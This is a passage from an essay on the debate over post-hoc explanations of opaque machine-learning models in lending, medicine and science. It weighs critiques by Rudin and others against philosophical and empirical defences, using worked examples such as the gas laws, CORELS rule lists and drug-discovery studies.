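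This would make it risky for a lender to pick a convenient explanation for each applicant, but the lender could still choose one convenient setting for all of them. Regulators could prevent that by prescribing the reference against which applicants are compared, such as applicants who only just passed. They would also have to decide how lenders should treat interactions between features.

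## Whether an inaccurate explanation can still give understanding

Even if a regulator prescribes the reference input and an auditor checks that lenders use it, a refusal letter still gives a simplified account of a complicated model. Some critics conclude that nobody should rely on post-hoc explanations for important decisions. Their case has four premises:

1. A simple explanation can't match a complex model everywhere. If it did, the lender could use the explanation in place of the model. So it must be wrong somewhere.
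2. Someone who gets an explanation of one decision can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.
3. An explanation that doesn't follow the model's own calculation is a rationalisation, which makes people feel they understand the model when they don't.
4. People can manage without such explanations, because they can use an equally accurate interpretable model or find other evidence that the model is safe.

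Rudin argues for premises 1 and 2 and also argues that interpretable models are available. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues for premise 3 and calls the result "ersatz understanding".

These critics agree about explanations but disagree about what should replace them. Rudin wants interpretable models for all high-stakes decisions. Babic and colleagues would keep an accurate black box for a task such as detecting irregular heartbeats, and rely on clinical trials to show that it works. They point out that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how the trials were designed, because they trust the regulator that approved the drugs. But they would accept a less accurate model that people can follow if it were used to allocate scarce dialysis machines, because patients need to know those rules in advance.

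Premise 1 applies best to explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's weighted sum. A gradient or a Shapley value is instead the exact value of a defined quantity, which summarises the model and leaves most of it out. Rudin comes close to this view when she suggests calling many explanations "summaries of predictions". A summary is expected to be incomplete, but people may read more into it than it contains.

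To support premise 2, Rudin imagines an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong, she argues, nobody can trust any of them. But a provider can find the cases where the two models disagree by running both. Cases where the explanation model matches the original's prediction but gives the wrong reason are much harder to find. In Rudin's example, a rule based on race imitates a model based on age and criminal history. An applicant who has only a letter can't check for either problem.

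### Learning from models that are false

Philosophers have mostly disputed premise 3. They point out that scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) gives the example of a subway map. The map distorts the distances between stations and the paths of the tunnels, which makes the network easier to understand, but it has to show the lines, stations and intersections correctly. Similarly, an engineer can use Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false.

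Philosophers call an explanation *factive* if everything in it has to be true. Páez argues that no explanation of an opaque model can meet this standard, and that researchers should instead aim for understanding, which allows some falsehood. He borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model is true enough if it is approximately right, or wrong only in ways or cases that don't matter for the purpose at hand.

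In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) uses the same idea to defend LIME. He describes the "rationalization objection" that LIME computes something very different from the model it explains and sometimes makes different predictions. Both are also true of idealised scientific models. A formula for the pressure of a gas doesn't follow the path of each molecule, and its answers are slightly off, yet people who use it understand something about gases. Fleisher concludes that an explanation can give genuine understanding even if it doesn't perfectly match the model's predictions or compute in the same way.

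This is a good answer to the view that every falsehood rules out understanding. It doesn't show that LIME gives understanding in any particular case, because some idealisations are bad. Defenders of post-hoc methods often cite Páez, but he has doubts about LIME himself. He thinks that people who only change inputs and watch the outputs are treating the model as an oracle, and can draw only weak conclusions about inputs they haven't tried. He prefers approximations that show how the parts of a model depend on one another, at least within some region.

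### Where the gas law fails

The ideal gas law is a useful falsehood partly because its users know roughly where it stops working. It relates pressure $P$, volume $V$, the amount of gas $n$ and temperature $T$:

$$PV=nRT$$

where $R$ is a constant. The law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. Johannes van der Waals corrected both assumptions in the nineteenth century:

$$\left(P+\frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V-nb)=nRT$$

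Here $a$ measures how strongly the molecules attract each other and $b$ how much space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin (27 °C), the two equations give:

| Volume | Pressure, ideal gas law | Pressure, van der Waals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 litres | 0.998 bar | 0.994 bar | 0.4% |
| 0.25 litres | 100 bar | 62 bar | 61% |

The second equation is also an approximation, but it shows an engineer what the simple law ignores, when that matters and roughly how large the error will be. The simple law leaves out the molecules' size and their attraction to each other. These hardly matter at ordinary pressure, because the molecules are far apart, but they matter a great deal in a compressed gas.

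People who read local explanations seldom know any of this. Most participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey couldn't say what the score axis of a plot meant. Someone who doesn't know which quantity a number represents can't know where it becomes unreliable. Páez, quoting earlier work by Brent Mittelstadt and others, accepts that a local approximation can mislead recipients who don't understand its limits. His account therefore implies that many explanations in use today fail to give understanding.

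Even a specialist can't tell from a gradient alone how far from the input it stays accurate. This is like having the ideal gas law without knowing the pressures at which it fails. A bound on the model's curvature would supply the missing information, but providers rarely report one.

It also matters which facts an idealisation distorts. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024), which looks for a way to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations, contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification. It might have been harmless in a model that only estimated pollution next to a motorway, but people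 wanted to compare roads with farms, and the 5 km limit distorted that comparison.

The two Shapley values of −1/2 in the lender's letter have a similar fault. They would be enough for a statistician who only wants to divide the score gap among the features, but they are misleading about what to change, which is the one thing that matters to the applicant.

### What a provider would have to report

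To give recipients something like an engineer's knowledge of the gas law, a provider would have to state what the explanation claims, over what range the claim holds and how often it turned out to be wrong. Suppose a bank uses attributions to advise applicants on their income, and has tested that advice by running the model on altered past applications. Sorted by the size of the change, the results might look like this, with invented figures:

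| Increase in yearly income | Score moved in the predicted direction |
|---|---|
| up to €2,000 | 97 of 100 cases |
| €2,000 to €5,000 | 84 of 100 cases |
| €5,000 to €10,000 | 61 of 100 cases |

An applicant could then see that the advice is reliable for a small raise but not for a large one. The figures would be based on the method's record with past applicants, so they would be less informative about someone unlike any of them. They would also go out of date when the bank replaced its model.

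The analogy with science has a weakness. Engineers have used the same gas law for generations and had many chances to notice its failures, but LIME produces a new simple model for each applicant, and usually nobody tests it before she reads it. Only the method can have a record of successes and failures, so a provider has to show that the method was tested on cases like hers.

Explanation methods can also disagree with each other, which Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, counts among the biggest problems they face. Scientists also use conflicting models of the same thing, as Páez notes, but they usually know which model suits which purpose. Someone who gets opposite signs from LIME and SHAP, as in the example of the boy on the Titanic, also needs to know which method suits their purpose, and neither set of numbers shows this.

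### Whether explanation is the right aim

In her 2020 paper *Against interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan questioned whether researchers should try to make models understandable. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes three problems from her paper that people hope explanations will solve. A doctor needs a justification for accepting a model's advice, a way to detect discrimination and a rational way to settle disagreements with the model.

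Each of these has at least a partial solution that requires no explanation. A record of the model's accuracy on similar patients can justify following it, and comparing error rates between groups can reveal discrimination. For disagreements, suppose a doctor is right about 80% of patients and the model about 90%, and that they make mistakes independently. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the probability that the model is right is

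$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.69$$

The doctor should favour the model's answer, but with much less confidence than its 90% accuracy suggests. This calculation treats all patients alike. If a heatmap shows that the model relied heavily on a metal implant, the doctor may have reason to trust it less for this patient. An explanation can therefore add information that the accuracy figures lack, if the doctor can judge what the highlighted region means.

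Páez objects that a record of accuracy can't justify trust when new data differ from the old, because the model may have learned patterns that no longer hold. This counts against Babic and colleagues' comparison with drugs, since a trial in one group of hospitals may not show how a model performs with another hospital's scanner. But it does little to support LIME. In the experiments on shortcuts, people easily overlooked such patterns in heatmaps, and testing the model at the new hospital would address the worry more directly.

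### The defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues think critics have judged post-hoc explanations by the wrong standard. They object to the idea that opaque models pose one problem with one solution, and want to keep explanations as one tool among several. Their main evidence is that explanations sometimes help people make better decisions. They cite the gain of 4.7 percentage points for radiologists with heatmaps, and a 2021 study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They call this *functional understanding*, which means knowing what a system will do without knowing how it does it.

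Hatherley and colleagues also compare explanations with the reasons that human experts give. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia at a glance can't describe what happened in her brain, so her stated reasons may be a reconstruction, but her colleagues still find them useful. They ask why software should have to meet a higher standard. One answer is that colleagues can question the doctor, compare her reasons with the patient's symptoms and learn over the years how far to trust her. A heatmap without such a history deserves less trust, so the comparison works better for explanations that people can test and whose record they know.

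In Zhou and colleagues' tests with planted features, SHAP was far from perfect but clearly better than a random map. According to one summary of the critics' case, any match between an explanation and the model's reasoning is "merely a matter of chance", which is too strong given this result.

Hatherley and colleagues further argue that an explanation can help justify a decision without being the model's actual reason, especially if doctors also learn how the developers built and tested the system. They admit a limit to this, using the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for new equipment and says there is no money, when he is really worried about his own job. Lack of money may be a good justification, but a colleague who finds the money will still be refused. A doctor can sometimes defend a diagnosis with reasons that aren't the model's. But the refused loan applicant, like the colleague,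 will act on the stated reason, so it has to be one that affects the outcome.

### Attributions that suggest an experiment

Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers who use explanations to generate hypotheses and then test them. Rudin also sees some diagnostic value in explanations. She describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. (The experiments on finding shortcuts suggest that this is too optimistic.) So critics and defenders agree more about this use of explanations than about any other.

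*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an inaccurate explanation can still give understanding. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts. A biologist may care little how a network computes its output if studying the network leads to a discovery about cells. Oh calls understanding gained this way *mediated understanding*, because it depends on the model's behaviour, the explanation method, the biologist's knowledge and an empirical test. He also requires scientists to say where their simplified account stops being true, a condition he calls *bounded factivity*.

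His case study is 2024 research on type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and others. They trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue stained with six markers for different kinds of cell and structure. Most accounts of the disease centre on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network focused on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures instead. Guided by attributions, the researchers defined features they could measure directly, such as the distance between fat cells and the islets that contain the hormone-producing cells. After they corrected for age, sex and body mass index, fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes.

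The attributions suggested what to measure. If 200 possible measurements were all unrelated to diabetes, testing every one at the usual 5% level would produce about ten false discoveries on average, while testing only five would produce 0.25. But that advantage exists only if the researchers test their idea on tissue that wasn't used to suggest it. Oh mentions no second group of patients, so the finding looks more like a well-specified hypothesis than a confirmed one. Even a confirmed association wouldn't show that the fat cells harm the islets.

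The search for antibiotics offers a stronger test. In 2024 Felix Wong and others reported measuring how 39,312 compounds affected *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and whether they harmed human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to score 12,076,365 other compounds. For promising compounds, an algorithm searched for a small part of the molecule that the networks would still rate as active on its own. The researchers used these parts to group compounds into possible new classes of antibiotic. Among the 283 compounds they tested in the laboratory, those in these classes were more often active. One class worked against drug-resistant strains and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice.

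Chemists could have used the networks' scores alone to pick compounds to test. The explanations added a guess about which part of a molecule made it active, so that chemists could look for related compounds. Comparing the groups of compounds found this way with groups based on ordinary chemical similarity would show how much that guess helped. Whether a compound kills bacteria in the laboratory, however, doesn't depend on whether the explanation correctly identified the atoms the network relied on.

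Attributions also led to an experiment in genetics. In 2021 Žiga Avsec and others introduced BPNet, a network that predicts from a stretch of DNA where certain proteins will attach to it. They used data on four proteins from mouse stem cells and proceeded in four steps:

1. They computed an attribution for every letter of the DNA, and collected short patterns that repeatedly got high scores.
2. They placed these patterns at different distances from each other in artificial sequences and ran the network on them.
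3. The network predicted that one protein, Sox2, helps another, Nanog, to attach, but that Nanog gives Sox2 little help.
4. They edited the DNA of living cells to break one pattern at a time, and measured where the proteins attached. The results supported the predicted one-way effect.

The attributions identified the patterns, the simulated changes turned them into a precise prediction, and the editing tested that prediction. A mistake in the attributions would have led to a failed experiment rather than a false belief about cells.

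A more recent example, by contrast, involved a mechanism that laboratory work had already established. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGenome, a larger model of this kind, and applied it to mutations found in some patients with leukaemia. Changing the DNA letter by letter and watching the model's output showed that the mutations create a new place for a protein called MYB to attach, which switches on a nearby cancer gene. The result isn't a discovery, but it is evidence that the method can recover a true cause.

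Attributions can help scientists choose which hypotheses to test even when most of the suggestions are wrong. If one in 100 plausible hypotheses is true, a scientist who picks at random needs 100 experiments on average to find a true one. If attributions raise the share to one in ten, she needs ten. Being wrong nine times out of ten would be unacceptable in letters to loan applicants, but in the laboratory such attributions still save her 90 experiments. However, attributions can also steer researchers away from true hypotheses, and nobody will notice if those hypotheses are never tested.

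Oh admits that his defence rests on a single case study and that he hasn't made bounded factivity measurable. The antibiotic and DNA studies suggest that these limitations matter less when an experiment follows, because the experiment reveals many of the errors. The limitations are more serious in fields where experiments are slow or impossible, since people may see no further evidence after an attractive heatmap.

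### How accurate interpretable models are

If an interpretable model is as accurate as a complex one, the case for explaining the complex one becomes much weaker. Rudin has good evidence that this happens with tabular data whose columns have a clear meaning. In a 2018 competition by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model that people could read directly. It was as accurate as the black boxes and won a prize. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she tried differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than a different algorithm would have.

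The three rules that matched COMPAS come from an algorithm called CORELS, which looks for the rule list $f$ that minimises

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, an additional rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to earn its place. If three rules misclassify 34% and ten rules 30%, the totals are 0.37 and 0.40, so the algorithm keeps the three. A smaller $\lambda$ would favour the ten. The resulting list for a county in Florida predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. (The published version therefore uses sex as well as age and criminal record.)

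Short models can also compare better with long ones in practice than in tests on clean data, because they have fewer entries to mistype. If each of COMPAS's 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. With only three entries, about 3% of forms will.

Matching COMPAS doesn't by itself show that three rules match the best modern algorithm because, as Rudin notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand. She cites other studies in which interpretable and standard methods predicted re-arrest about equally well. But a test may be too small to detect a difference that matters. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so such a test could easily miss a difference of one point. If a lender decided a million applications with a model one point less accurate, it would make 10,000 more mistakes.

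Rudin offers a reason to expect good interpretable models in many fields. A limited dataset usually can't single out one best model, and many different models predict almost equally well. She calls these models the *Rashomon set* and argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a theory, and it doesn't prove that a simple model exists. Finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box.

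The dispute is mainly about images, language and genetic sequences, where a single pixel or letter means little by itself. Fleisher reports that many developers think deep networks are clearly better at tasks such as visual recognition and translation. Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin about simple patient records but expect lower accuracy for scans and genes. Rudin's counterexample is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical head or wing, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it came from. But like the language model with built-in concepts, it is transparent mainly in its last step. A deep network still computes the similarities, so a person can see that the model scored two heads as similar but not why.

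An interpretable model doesn't prevent every misleading explanation either. Rudin suggests models that list separate grounds for refusal, each sufficient on its own. A bank could then use hundreds of grounds and show each applicant only one that applied to her. If the lender with two requirements did this, the applicant who fails both would get a letter with an exact reason that was useless as advice, because meeting that one requirement would still not get her the loan. To give her useful advice, the lender has to tell her every ground that applies.

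Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital or court could then compare their accuracy before accepting a model that needs a separate explanation, though it would still have to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for interpretability.
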